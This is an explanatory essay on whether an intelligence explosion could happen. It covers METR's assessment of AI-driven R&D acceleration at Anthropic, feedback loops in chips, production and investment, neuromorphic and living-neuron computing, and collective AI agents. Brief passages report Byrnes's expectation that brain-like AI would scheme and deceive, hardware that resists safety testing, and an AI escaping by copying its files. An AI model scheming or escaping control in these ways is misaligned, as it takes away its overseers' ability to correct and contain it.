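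Anthropic warns against treating the 52 as a gain in real training, because the result depends on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves. Google's experts had already worked on Gemini's training code, so it had far less left to improve. Comparing Claude models is more informative. In eleven months, Claude went from somewhat below what a skilled person could achieve in a working day to far above it.

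### Can developers tell how much AI helps?

A controlled experiment has shown that people who use AI can be badly wrong about how much it speeds up their work, so asking them is an unreliable way to measure the gain. In early 2025, METR recruited 16 experienced open-source developers to work on 246 real tasks in projects they knew well, and randomly chose the tasks for which they could use AI. The developers took 19% longer when they were allowed to use AI. They had expected it to reduce their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had reduced it by 20%.

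That experiment is weak evidence about the tools of late 2026. METR later repeated it with newer tools and thought that AI was probably speeding developers up by then. But the result was unreliable because some developers no longer wanted to do certain tasks without AI and kept those tasks out of the experiment. Such experiments get harder to run as AI becomes more useful, because fewer people are willing to work without it.

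Surveys avoid that problem but again rely on unreliable self-reports. In the survey by METR (2026) that Cunningham and colleagues cite, the median technical worker reported working three times as fast with AI, well above the 1.4- to 2-fold gain in the value of their work. Value can rise less than speed because people use some of the time they save on less important tasks. The respondents estimated that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and twice as valuable in March 2026, and expected it to reach 2.5 times in March 2027. The upward trend is more believable than the individual figures, since people who overestimate by a similar amount each time can still notice a change.

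METR (2026) has criticised Anthropic for relying on such evidence. Its review of the company's February risk report found that a staff survey offered little evidence about the overall risk, partly because of the small sample and the way the questions were framed. By October, Anthropic staff were estimating in informal Slack polls that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR considered this very weak evidence, because staff had put little effort into their answers and individual gains don't produce an equal gain for the whole company.

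### How much faster is Anthropic moving?

METR therefore looked at results. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, it studied Anthropic's staffing, training compute and benchmark scores, including those of unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 employees. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes the main finding that since October 2025 the company's models have been gaining points on its capability index 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Anthropic had put the figure at 1.7 without the newest unreleased models, so people who see only public models may notice an acceleration late.

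The interval leaves out much of the uncertainty. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 if it includes other companies' models. The index consists of tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate progress in messier work. METR also acknowledged that progress may have been unusually slow in the earlier period, which would make the recent pace look more exceptional than it is.

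Outsiders cannot check most of the reasoning in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The report states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers go faster. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed with many of METR's conclusions and accepted that the redactions make them harder to check, in a response quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

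METR tentatively estimates that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. If the pace rose from 1 to 2, AI's growing contribution added 0.8, and without it the pace would have been about 1.2. This excludes the help AI was already giving in the earlier period. In August, Anthropic compared its research with what it would have achieved without AI. Its public report put the gain at "not yet" a factor of 2. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version had a central estimate just below 2 and described a higher true figure as plausible. The two comparisons have different baselines, but both suggest that AI had brought a roughly twofold gain, far below the 12-fold gain that staff reported.

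The gain came mainly from AI assisting people. METR concluded that AI could not yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own, but saw signs that fully autonomous work would soon play a larger part. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research.

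Chan and colleagues use calculations by Cunningham and colleagues to judge that AI's productivity gains are still below the threshold for self-sustaining acceleration, but that newer systems are probably bringing them close to it. METR saw no major obstacle in algorithms, computing power or data that would stop progress over the following 12 months. It had little confidence in this forecast because its view of the possible obstacles had changed several times during the eleven weeks.

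## Could chips, factories and investment drive an explosion?

The software loop may be too weak to keep accelerating on the chips a company already has. But AI could also design better chips, build more chip factories and earn the money to pay for both. These loops are slower, but they add computing power for experiments, which a purely software explosion would lack. Several loops together can also sustain an acceleration even if each is too weak to do so alone.

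### Software, chip technology and chip production

In March 2025, Tom Davidson, Rose Hadshar and William MacAskill of Forethought distinguished three feedback loops. In the software loop, AI improves algorithms, data and training methods. In the chip-technology loop, AI does the research and design work of companies such as Nvidia (the largest designer of AI chips), TSMC (the Taiwanese manufacturer of nearly all of them) and ASML (the Dutch maker of the most advanced lithography machines). The same factories then produce better chips, which can run more and better AI researchers. In the chip-production loop, AI and robots make more chips by mining the materials and building and running the factories.

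The authors expect AI to automate these loops in that order. Software work is entirely digital, and AI companies can collect training data from their own staff. Chip research is harder to automate because specialists inside other companies pass much of the knowledge to one another, and many tests require physical experiments. Chip production also needs advanced robots, which have improved relatively slowly.

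"Three Types of Intelligence Explosion" describes a software explosion, which needs only the first loop, an AI-technology explosion, which needs the first two, and a full-stack explosion, which needs all three. Each type adds a loop to the one before because the earlier loops would probably still be running when the later ones began.

| Loop | Main delay | Possible gain in effective compute before physical limits | Chance that the loop alone could sustain acceleration | Who gains power |
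|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | about three months to train a new model | about a trillionfold | 50% | owners of existing chips and algorithms, mostly in the US |
| Chip technology | many months to adapt factories and make the new chips | about a millionfold | 65% | also chip suppliers in Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands |
| Chip production | years to build factories | about 100,000-fold using energy captured on Earth | 80% | also countries that can expand industry quickly, such as China and the Gulf states |

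In recent years, a thousandfold increase in effective compute has produced about as much progress as the step from GPT-2 to GPT-3. The software loop could therefore produce about four more steps of that size, the chip-technology loop two, and the chip-production loop nearly two. Capturing all of the sun's energy in space would add another three.

These limits are very uncertain. The software figure is based on the assumption that the first AI to match top human experts takes 10^29 operations to train, while a person learns with the equivalent of about 10^24. Matching human learning efficiency would bring a 100,000-fold gain, and the authors guess that a further ten-millionfold gain is possible. For chips, they expect only about a hundredfold gain from the current kind of technology. The rest would require chips that operate close to Landauer's limit, the minimum energy that ordinary computation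 must use to erase one bit of information.

The chances in the table are also rough judgements, and they leave out regulation and conflict. Confidence is higher for chips than for software because each doubling of resources for chip research has historically produced roughly five doublings of computing power per dollar. This is compatible with the finding that chip progress now takes 18 times as many researchers as in the 1970s. An 18-fold increase is about four doublings of staff, while chips that double in performance every two years do so about twenty times in four decades. But the historical figure includes spending on experiments and equipment, so AI researchers who contributed only their thinking would achieve less.

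In chip production, twice as many robots can build twice as many robots and factories, which is enough to keep growth at a steady percentage rate. If the robots also improve their own design, growth accelerates, unless the difficulty of extracting raw materials rises faster than technology can offset it.

The three types of explosion would distribute power very differently. In a software explosion, one country or even one company could pull far ahead without needing much from anyone else. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, 72% of the AI computing power sold since 2022 has ended up in the US and about 10% in China. In an AI-technology explosion, the leader would depend on foreign chip suppliers, who would gain considerable influence. A full-stack explosion would spread power most widely, because it would also require mining, construction and energy on a huge scale.

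### Income that buys more chips

In a fourth loop, more capable AI earns more money, which pays for more computing power, which produces more capable AI. Cunningham and colleagues point out that this can happen within a single company or across a whole economy, and that it plainly already happens within companies. More customers can also generate more training data.

Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the four months to April 2026, according to *American AI Companies Can't Get Enough Chips* (2026), a report from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts the company's spending on computing and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

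The loop is weaker for the industry than for one company. A single company can buy more chips without affecting their price much, but when all companies try to buy more at once, some of the extra money only raises prices. This has already happened with the H100, an Nvidia chip from 2022. CNAS reports that renting one cost more in 2026 than it had several years earlier, although computing power normally gets much cheaper over time.

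### How weak loops add up

Suppose a group of AI researchers works on both software and chips. Each time the total research done so far doubles, software becomes about 1.52 times as efficient (0.6 doublings) and chips become about 1.41 times as fast (0.5 doublings). The number of AI researchers rises in proportion to both software efficiency and chip speed.

Each doubling of total research takes twice as much work as the one before. If only software improves, 1.52 times as many researchers have to do twice the work, so the next doubling takes about 32% longer. If only chips improve, there are 1.41 times as many researchers, and the next doubling takes 41% longer. But if both improve, there are 1.52 × 1.41 = 2.14 times as many researchers, and the next doubling takes about 7% less time.

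| What improves | First doubling of research | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software only | 12 months | 15.8 | 20.9 | 27.6 |
| Chips only | 12 months | 17.0 | 24.0 | 33.9 |
| Both | 12 months | 11.2 | 10.4 | 9.7 |

In this example the returns to research simply add up to 1.1 (0.6 + 0.5), which is more than 1. The example leaves out the time it takes to manufacture the new chips, which would delay the gains from the chip loop.

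In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) work out when growth accelerates in a whole economy, where research in each sector can speed up research in the others and higher output pays for more research. They put the strengths of these links in a matrix and calculate its dominant eigenvalue, a number that measures how strongly the whole network feeds back on itself. Growth accelerates if this number is above 1.

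Cunningham and colleagues found that the software loop has only a little over half the strength it needs for an explosion, but they tested that loop alone, partly because the economic loops are slower. Their full condition adds two economic terms to the software loop's strength, one for income spent on training compute and data and another for income spent on experiments and running AI researchers. These terms could make up the shortfall, although the acceleration would then have to wait for new chips.

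Davidson, Halperin and colleagues calculate in *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, a column about their paper, that AI would have to take over only 13% of the tasks in every sector for growth to become explosive. Automating 8% would double the economy's long-run growth rate. Automating a task in chip research contributes about ten times as much to explosive growth as automating one in the production of ordinary goods and services, because chip research has had such high returns. In one simulation where AI does all software research and 5% of the work in other sectors, output reaches infinity within six years.

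The calculation behind the 13% assumes that enough AI work on some tasks can always make up for a shortage of human work on others, so the figure is not a forecast. Tadepalli's model, by contrast, limits how far AI work can do this. Davidson and colleagues accept that such bottlenecks matter, but argue that growth could still become explosive if AI learned new tasks fast enough. They also note that an economy just above the threshold might take many decades to reach the very fast phase.

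### What limits the supply of chips in 2026

By January 2026 the world's AI chips had the computing power of more than 15 million H100s and needed over 10 gigawatts of electricity, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). Epoch AI estimates that this total computing power tripled in 2025. But it found that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown more slowly, about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023. If sales keep growing at this rate, growth in the total will eventually slow to the same rate.

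Most of this growth comes from spending rather than better technology. Computing power per dollar doubles about every two and a half years, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026). That is about 1.3-fold growth a year, so spending has to grow about 1.9-fold a year to account for the rest. Chip technology would have to improve more than twice as fast as it does now to contribute as much as spending.

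However, the potential AI workforce is growing faster than raw computing power. Running AI agents also depends on how fast chips can move data through memory and to one another. Using a measure that includes these speeds, Epoch AI found that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing power grew 2.6-fold.

Memory is one of the tightest constraints. AI chips use high-bandwidth memory, which stacks ordinary memory chips to move data faster, and three companies make most of it. According to Epoch AI, AI chips used more than 90% of this memory in 2025 but made up only about 12% of the most advanced processors. AI companies can therefore get more processors by outbidding phone makers, but they can't get much more high-bandwidth memory this way because AI chips already use most of it. Making more of it leaves less ordinary memory for phones and computers, because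 each gigabyte uses three to four times as much silicon. The head of SK Hynix, one of the three manufacturers, has said the shortage could continue until 2030.

New factories take two to four years to build, and sometimes longer. TSMC's customers had reserved all the capacity of its planned fourth plant in Arizona before construction began. Chipmakers have also been cautious about expanding, because previous booms left them with too many factories and bankrupted many memory companies. CNAS found that TSMC and the main memory companies invested less in 2023 and 2024 than in 2022, despite the rush for AI chips. Better AI would not directly make chipmakers less cautious, since they are unsure whether the demand will last.

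Electricity for data centres was the most common constraint in 2024 and 2025, and it could become the main one again. Chips have become more energy-efficient at about the same rate as they have become cheaper per calculation, so twice the spending still requires about twice the power. The shortages can also reinforce each other. A company that expects to wait for a grid connection orders fewer chips, which gives chipmakers less reason to build factories.

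Financing may become harder too. Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Oracle planned to invest almost $700 billion in 2026, most of it in AI infrastructure. If their investment grew 1.9-fold a year, it would reach about $1.3 trillion in 2027 and $4.8 trillion in 2029. Companies could hardly sustain that growth unless AI added trillions of dollars to the economy, so the economic loop would have to extend far beyond the AI industry.

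### Why hardware would be slower and easier to see

At current rates, software and hardware improve at broadly similar speeds. If algorithmic efficiency triples each year, it grows a thousandfold in a little over six years, while computing power that grows 2.5-fold a year takes about seven and a half. But AI could speed up software more than hardware, because AI researchers could find and test a software improvement in days, whereas a better factory design helps only after someone builds the factory.

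Under Ord's condition, such delays rule out singular growth unless they shrink towards zero, but chip production could still grow extremely fast. Forethought notes that a population of fruit flies, each with a small brain, can double in about a day, and thinks effective compute could conceivably double about that often eventually, roughly 100 times as fast as in early 2025. But chips, unlike fly brains, can run arbitrary software, and they may take longer to make.

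A large expansion of hardware would be difficult to hide. Epoch AI uses satellite images and permits to follow data centre construction, and customs records to estimate where chips go. By September 2026 it was tracking 86 sites with an estimated 44% of the world's AI computing power, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. That leaves more than half untracked, and satellite images cannot show what the chips are doing. A software explosion, by contrast, could happen inside existing buildings, and most of the evidence would be in company records, such as those Anthropic redacted from METR's report.

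### When a hardware explosion could follow a software one

Forethought describes three scenarios that it considers fairly plausible. In the gradual one, software and chip technology cannot sustain acceleration, even together, so progress continues at about its 2020–2024 pace until robots can build chip factories. It then accelerates until effective compute doubles every few months or faster.

In the bumpy scenario, a software explosion makes AI about a thousand times as efficient and then fades. AI companies would have much better systems but would still have to wait for factories, so a second, hardware-driven explosion would come later and start slowly.

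In the rapid scenario, software improves at least a millionfold within months. The resulting AI shortens the delays in making chips and building factories, so the hardware loops are already fast when software progress starts to slow. To do this, AI would have to speed up construction and the production of specialised machines as well as design, and persuade or replace cautious suppliers. The current shortages make the gradual and bumpy scenarios more likely unless the software gains are very large.

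But a company in the middle of a software explosion could get more hardware without waiting for new factories. Epoch AI notes that the leading AI laboratories do not use much of the world's AI computing power. If a company's AI suddenly became far more valuable, the company could outbid other users for existing chips and keep its software loop going for longer, without any new construction for outsiders to see.

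## Could brain-inspired chips or living neurons start one?

A human brain runs on about 20 watts and learns from far less data than an AI model needs. Shortages of electricity and training data could slow an intelligence explosion, so hardware that worked like a brain might remove both obstacles. Engineers are trying to build such hardware with neuromorphic chips, and biologists are growing living nerve cells on electrodes.

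Schottlender, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Biological Intelligence*, compare the brain with El Capitan, the world's most powerful supercomputer in February 2026. El Capitan performs 1.742 exaflops (an exaflop is a billion billion calculations a second) and uses 29.6 megawatts. They cite an estimate that the brain performs about one exaflop, which would make it roughly 850,000 times as energy-efficient. The brain's figure is very uncertain because nerve cells do not do arithmetic, so researchers have to guess how many calculations their activity is equivalent to.

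Most people who make this argument promise computing that uses less energy rather than an intelligence explosion. In *Princeton scientists integrate living neurons into a computer for energy-efficient AI* (2026), Tian-Ming Fu, who helped to build a small computer from living brain cells at Princeton University, calls energy "the real bottleneck for AI in the near future". The Swiss company FinalSpark says its living processors use about a million times less energy than digital chips, according to The Next Web's *A data centre rack running on living neurons*. Others have larger ambitions. Zhejiang University describes its neuromorphic computer as a stepping stone to artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI with roughly human-level ability across the board. *In vitro neurons learn and exhibit sentience* (Kagan, Kitchen and colleagues, 2022) suggests that general intelligence made from living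 cells could in theory arrive before AGI. But none of them describes a machine that helps to build a better version of itself.

Greater energy efficiency alone would produce one large jump in effective compute. Even if electricity were the only limit on AI, a millionfold energy saving would equal about six years of growth at the recent rate of tenfold a year. For progress to keep accelerating, AI running on the new hardware would have to continue improving that hardware.

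### How neuromorphic chips work

An ordinary chip keeps its memory and processors apart, and moving data between them takes time and energy. A neuromorphic chip puts memory beside each of many small processors. Its artificial neurons communicate in spikes, which are brief signals like those of nerve cells. A neuron adds up the spikes it receives and sends one of its own only if the total passes a threshold. Neurons use very little power while silent, so the chip saves the most energy when only a few are active at a time.

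*A Computational Perspective on NeuroAI and Synthetic Biological Intelligence* (Patel, Tanveer and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways to teach such a chip. Engineers can train a network on ordinary hardware and then load the finished connection strengths onto the chip. This saves energy when the network runs, but not when it trains. Alternatively, the chip can adjust its own connections as it works, for example by strengthening a connection when one neuron repeatedly fires just before another. Intel's Loihi chips can learn this way. The second method is closer to how brains learn and, unlike the first, might reduce the need for huge training runs.

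In 2024 Intel put 1,152 Loihi 2 chips into Hala Point, a machine the size of a microwave oven. It can hold 1.15 billion artificial neurons and 128 billion synapses, the connections between them, and it uses at most 2,600 watts. Sandia National Laboratories, which received the machine, said that several laboratories had already shown brain-inspired computing to be faster, more accurate and more energy-efficient than conventional computing, but at a smaller scale.

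A larger machine started up in Dresden in April 2025. According to TU Dresden's *Milestone for energy-efficient AI systems* (2025), it has 35,000 SpiNNaker2 chips with more than five million processor cores in total, and its builders say it will simulate up to 5 billion neurons in real time. SpiNNaker2 simulates neurons in software, which makes it more flexible than Loihi 2, whose dedicated circuits fit more neurons into the same area. *The SpiNNaker2 chip* (2026) notes that the software for running the system at large scale was still in development.

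Zhejiang University's Darwin Monkey has 960 chips and more than 2 billion neurons, and typically uses about 2,000 watts. It has over 100 billion synapses, according to insideHPC's *Chinese Researchers Unveil ‘Brain-Like’ Computer with 2 Billion Pulsed Neurons* (2025). The university has used it to simulate the brains of worms, zebrafish, mice and macaques at various scales. It also runs a brain-inspired version of the Chinese language model DeepSeek, which can write text and solve mathematical problems. The DeepSeek demonstration is the closest to mainstream AI, but ordinary chips can do the same work, and it does not show that the new hardware makes a model more capable.

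### Computing with living cells

Biological computing replaces the artificial neurons with real ones. The usual procedure has five steps:

1. Scientists turn skin or blood cells into stem cells, and the stem cells into nerve cells.
2. They grow the nerve cells on a chip covered with electrodes, where the cells connect to one another. Some laboratories use a flat layer, and others use organoids, which are small balls of brain tissue.
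3. A computer translates a task into electrical pulses and delivers them through some of the electrodes.
4. Other electrodes record how the cells respond, and the computer turns the response into an action.
5. The computer sends the cells a feedback signal that depends on how the action turned out.

Throughout, the equipment has to supply nutrients and remove waste.

Kagan and colleagues used this procedure to teach human and mouse cells to play Pong, a video game in which a paddle has to hit a ball. Pulses from eight electrodes indicated where the ball was through their position and rate. Activity in one region of the culture moved the paddle up, and activity in another moved it down. After a hit, all the electrodes delivered a short, regular signal. After a miss, they delivered four seconds of unpredictable stimulation. The researchers were testing a theory that nerve cells act to make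 their input more predictable. If so, the cells should learn to avoid misses.

The study compared the first 5 minutes of play with the next 15 over 399 sessions. Both kinds of culture hit the ball more times in a row in the later period. Three control groups did not improve: electrodes with no cells, cells that moved the paddle but received no information about the ball, and a simulated paddle driven by random noise. In another 486 sessions, the researchers varied the feedback. Only cultures that received both the regular and the unpredictable signals improved. Cultures that could still sense the ball but got no feedback did not improve, so electrical stimulation alone did not explain the improvement.

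This is good evidence of very simple learning. Even late in the sessions, only one of the three control groups had significantly fewer long rallies, defined as more than three hits, than the human cells. The human cells also started out worse than the controls, so part of their improvement was catching up. The title's claim of "sentience" is much weaker than it sounds, because the paper defines the word as being responsive to sensory impressions through adaptive internal processes. Several of the researchers, including Kagan, worked for Cortical Labs, an Australian company that now sells biological computers.

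A team at the University of California, Santa Cruz, used mouse organoids for a harder control problem, balancing a virtual pole on a moving cart. The strength of the electrical signals sent to an organoid represented how far the pole was leaning, and the organoid's response pushed the cart. Each attempt lasted until the pole fell. If the last five attempts were no longer on average than the last 20, an AI program chose some of the neurons to stimulate before the next attempt, and it learned from the results which choices helped. According to UC Santa Cruz's *Brain organoids can be trained to solve a goal-directed task*, organoids trained this way met the standard for success 46% of the time, compared with 4.5% for organoids whose neurons were stimulated at random.

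The comparison with random training shows that the choice of neurons mattered. But some of the learning happened in the AI coach, and after a 45-minute rest the organoids had lost what they had gained. David Haussler, one of the team's leaders, thinks more complex organoids with several brain regions might remember for longer. He also said the aim was to study the brain and its diseases, "not to replace robotic controllers and other kinds of computers".

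Cortical Labs wants to sell computing that uses living human neurons. In March 2026 it unveiled a small data centre in Melbourne that runs on its CL1 computers, and on 6 August it showed a rack of 20 in Singapore with the National University of Singapore and the data centre company DayOne. Each CL1 holds about 800,000 neurons, according to IO+'s *World's first data center rack with living neurons unveiled* (2026), and they last about six months. A graduate student has programmed the company's system to play the shooting game DOOM. The Singapore partners present the rack as a way to save electricity, but The Next Web points out that they have published no benchmark of how much work it does per watt. Bloomberg Law's *Human Brain Cells Run New Data Centers in Singapore, Melbourne* (2026) says the technology is "years or decades away" from challenging mainstream computing.

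### How much hardware would match a brain?

A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, which is as many as 107,500 CL1 units with 800,000 neurons each. At the company's figure of 25 watts per unit, they would use about 2.7 megawatts. A full rack with its life support uses 800 to 1,000 watts, and on that basis the total would be 4.3 to 5.4 megawatts. The cells themselves may be as efficient as those in a brain, but with the pumps, heating and electronics, the system would use well over 100,000 times as much power as a brain.

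| Hardware | Basis of the estimate | Units needed | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human brain | – | 1 | 20 watts |
| Hala Point | maximum number of neurons | 75 | 0.2 megawatts |
| Hala Point | neurons per chip in a fruit-fly simulation | 6,400 | 17 megawatts |
| CL1 | neurons, with 25 watts a unit | 107,500 | 2.7 megawatts |
| CL1 | neurons, with the power use of full racks | 107,500 | 4.3–5.4 megawatts |

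The two estimates for Hala Point differ so much because real brains are hard to fit onto the chips. *Small-scale neural simulation of Caenorhabditis elegans on Loihi-2 using NeuroML2Loihi* (2026) describes how another team loaded the wiring of a fruit fly's brain, about 140,000 neurons and 50 million synapses, onto Loihi 2 chips. The team needed 12 chips, even though a single chip can nominally hold a million neurons and about 110 million synapses, more than the whole fly brain contains.

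The number of neurons is a crude measure of a machine's capacity. The Dresden machine's figure of 5 billion is based on 1,000 neurons per core, according to eeNews Europe's *World’s largest neuromorphic supercomputer aims at 10bn neurons*. A SpiNNaker2 system for Leipzig University has only about 650,000 cores, but Silicon Saxony's *SpiNNcloud Expands in Germany with Leipzig University AI and HPC System* (2025) reports at least 10.5 billion neurons for it, or about 16,000 per core. A machine with an eighth of the cores can hardly simulate twice as many neurons unless they are much simpler or do much less.

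Artificial neurons are also far simpler than real ones. Patel and colleagues report that they needed an artificial network with five to eight hidden layers to imitate the behaviour of a single human neuron. Living neurons don't have to be imitated, but a dish of them lacks the specialised regions and long-range connections of a brain. The Singapore rack has about as many neurons as a frog, but nobody has shown that it can do anything like what a frog does.

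### Why living tissue makes a slow feedback loop

AI software suits a feedback loop because it is easy to copy, and each copy starts with everything the original learned. Digital neuromorphic chips can share this advantage, because engineers can load the same connection strengths onto many of them.

Living neurons can't start an intelligence explosion. Their skills depend on the connections and chemistry of one culture, and nobody knows how to read these out and recreate them in another dish, so each new culture has to learn from the beginning. Spichak (2026) reports in *Biocomputing* that Fred Jordan, a founder of FinalSpark, considers training the biggest challenge in the field. An organoid also keeps firing and changing by itself, whereas an artificial network stays the same until somebody changes it.

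The generation time would be long too. In the Pong study, mouse cells showed regular bursts of activity after about 14 days. Human cells took 73 days with one method and 14 to 24 days with another. Organoids mature over about a year, and Thomas Hartung, who works on biological computing at Johns Hopkins University, thinks a system that really learns might then need several years of training. Cells that last six months would die long before that training ended. A system of 107,500 CL1 units would need about 590 replacements a day to stay the same size, and each replacement would have to be trained from scratch.

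AI might speed up parts of this work. FinalSpark has connected a language model to its organoids to let the model run experiments on them, and Jordan judged the research similar in quality to what people would have done with the same tools. A more capable model could find better ways to train the cells or keep them alive. The experiments would still have to wait for the cells to grow, unless the model found a way to make them mature much faster.

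Neuromorphic chips are a more plausible part of an explosion, because new software for them can spread immediately. But improving the chips themselves means designing and manufacturing new ones, which takes about as long as it does for ordinary chips. They also have to compete with conventional hardware, which keeps improving. Genewein and colleagues estimate that better chips and algorithms cut the cost of running a fixed AI task at least fourfold a year. If that continued for a decade, the cost would fall about a millionfold, so a brain-inspired computer that took ten years to perfect would need an enormous advantage to matter.

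### Brain-like AI on ordinary chips

The way the brain learns may matter more than what it is made of. Steven Byrnes, a safety researcher at the Astera Institute, expects today's language models to level off before they become truly dangerous. In *The Man Who Might SOLVE AI Alignment*, Shapira says Byrnes sees the real threat in "brain-like AGI" based on actor-critic reinforcement learning, in which one part of a system chooses actions while another learns to predict how well they will turn out.

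Byrnes points out that the cortex, the folded outer layer of the brain, has a similar structure throughout, and that the instructions for building a brain have to fit into a fairly small genome. Yet people with essentially the same brains invented farming, science and rockets, none of which evolution had prepared them for. Byrnes concludes that human intelligence comes mostly from a fairly simple learning algorithm that nobody has yet discovered. He guesses that a single gaming graphics card could run this algorithm and even train it to human level.

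If so, the transition could be extremely sudden. Byrnes expects that once such a system does anything impressive, researchers would need no more than about 30 person-years of work to reach superintelligence. That might take up to two years, or it might happen within one training run. The cause would be that AI had suddenly become easy to improve, which Bostrom calls low recalcitrance. AI systems would not have to do any of the research beforehand, so the transition would begin as a sudden discovery rather than an intelligence explosion, although self-improvement could then speed it up further. The transition would also need no new chips or factories.

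The guess about hardware is the easiest part to question. The human brain has about 100 trillion synapses. Storing one byte for each would take 100 terabytes, thousands of times the memory of a gaming graphics card. Byrnes's estimate can be right only if the brain's algorithm needs far less storage than that. This is possible, because nerve cells are slow and unreliable, and evolution may have compensated by adding more of them.

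A deeper disagreement is about why people learn from so little data. Patel and colleagues attribute some of this ability to evolution, which they compare to the pretraining of an AI model, because animals are born able to detect threats and pick out features of what they see. If evolution accounts for most of it, developers would have to reproduce what evolution built in as well as copy the brain's learning rule. The small size of the genome limits how much evolution can have built in, which favours Byrnes's view, but it does not show that the rest is simple enough for a small team to find.

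Language models have also gone further than Byrnes expected. He argued that they learn mainly by imitating human text, so existing human knowledge is their natural ceiling. Genewein and colleagues list several results from 2026 that go beyond it, including an AI-constructed proof that a form of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can break down in finite time. But Byrnes's own test was whether language models could found a company and build it up to a billion dollars in annual revenue with no human help, which requires years of learning from experience. He doubted they ever would. Even if he is wrong about the ceiling, a much more efficient algorithm could still exist, and language models might find it.

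### Copying a whole brain

Brain emulation would not require scientists to understand the brain's algorithm. They would map an individual brain in enough detail to simulate it on a computer, ideally with the person's knowledge and skills intact. Because the emulation would be software, they could copy it immediately, pause it, or run it faster on better hardware. A laboratory that emulated one excellent AI researcher could soon have thousands of copies working to make emulations cheaper, a feedback loop without the delays of living tissue.

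The first emulation would be hard to build. The fruit fly simulation on Loihi 2 is an early step, but a human brain has about 600,000 times as many neurons, and a map of the wiring does not show how strong each connection is or how it changes with learning. If the brain does about an exaflop of computation, El Capitan could run only one emulation at human speed, and a simulation that followed every cell in detail might need much more computing power. Commenters on *Biological superintelligence*, an essay in favour of this route, thought emulation was unlikely to come before AGI. Emulation therefore seems more likely to result from an intelligence explosion than to start one.

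### Would brain-like systems be safer?

*Biological superintelligence* argues that they would be, because a mind that closely resembles a human one would avoid alignment and control problems altogether. The idea is most persuasive for an emulation of a particular person, which would presumably keep that person's conscience and affections. But people differ greatly in how they use power, and an emulation with extra neurons or thousands of copies of itself would be in a position no human has ever been in.

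Byrnes's brain-like AI would have less in common with people. It would learn the way the brain does, but its developers would have to decide what it found rewarding, and nobody knows how to specify rewards that would reliably make it kind. He expects such systems to be more prone to scheming and deception than language models, and according to Shapira he puts the chance of "doom" at 90%. The disagreement is largely about which parts of a brain the developers would copy. A dish of cortical cells doesn't have human motives either, but it raises the question of whether the cells could eventually become conscious.

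Some brain-inspired hardware would also be hard to inspect. In their study of the safety of neuromorphic hardware, Rager and Webster were most concerned about networks of tiny wires that assemble themselves when a drop of liquid dries on a surface. Every device comes out different, and its wires store what it has learned. Researchers cannot save an exact copy, change one connection and run the same test again, as they can with a digital model. A safety test on one device may therefore reveal little about the next.

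Such devices might also be cheap to make without a chip factory, which would make them hard for governments to track. Rager and Webster found only one paragraph about misaligned AI in a 97-page review of neuromorphic computing. They thought the immediate risk was limited because existing wire networks had mostly short-term memory and nobody could train them reliably. They suggested watching for long-term memory as a warning sign. These concerns apply much less to Hala Point or the Dresden machine, because engineers can read and reset their digital circuits.

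The same property can also make a system easier to contain. An AI model can escape by sending its files to another computer, but a culture of nerve cells whose skills exist only in one dish has no files to send. Turning off its pumps would stop it.

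## Could many AI systems working together start one?

A company can run thousands of copies of an AI model and have them work together. If such a team can do research that no single copy could do, AI could become more capable even while the individual models stay the same. In *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) expect the next intelligence explosion to be social, and to come from billions of people interacting with hundreds of billions of AI agents. They think the usual picture of a single enormous mind improving itself is "almost certainly wrong".

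### The argument from history

Evans and colleagues argue that human intelligence is already collective. Primates became more intelligent as their social groups grew. Language then let knowledge build up over generations. Writing, law and bureaucracy later coordinated people over longer periods than any participant could plan for. The Sumerian system of grain accounts worked even though the scribes who kept them did not understand what the accounts did for the wider economy. Evans and colleagues see language models as the next step because the models learn from what people have written for one another.

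They expect much of the new intelligence to come from "centaurs", teams of people and AIs in which one person might direct many agents, or one AI might serve many people. An agent with a hard problem could also make copies of itself, give each copy a part of the problem and combine the results. Each copy could divide its own part in the same way.

The history supports this less well than it seems to. Writing and law were useful only to a species whose individual brains could already handle language. Genewein and colleagues also point out that culture produced most of humanity's recent advances because genes change slowly, whereas an AI system's code and design can change quickly, so improvements to individual systems may matter much more for AI. The earlier social changes also took centuries or longer. Evans and colleagues give no growth rate for the next one, and when they write that the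 explosion is "already here", they mean that intelligence is being organised in a new way, not that years of AI progress are happening in months.

### Debates inside a single model

Their main experimental evidence comes from reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer. *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* (Kim, Lai and colleagues, 2026), which Evans and Agüera y Arcas co-wrote, argues that these models reason better because they simulate a discussion among several points of view.

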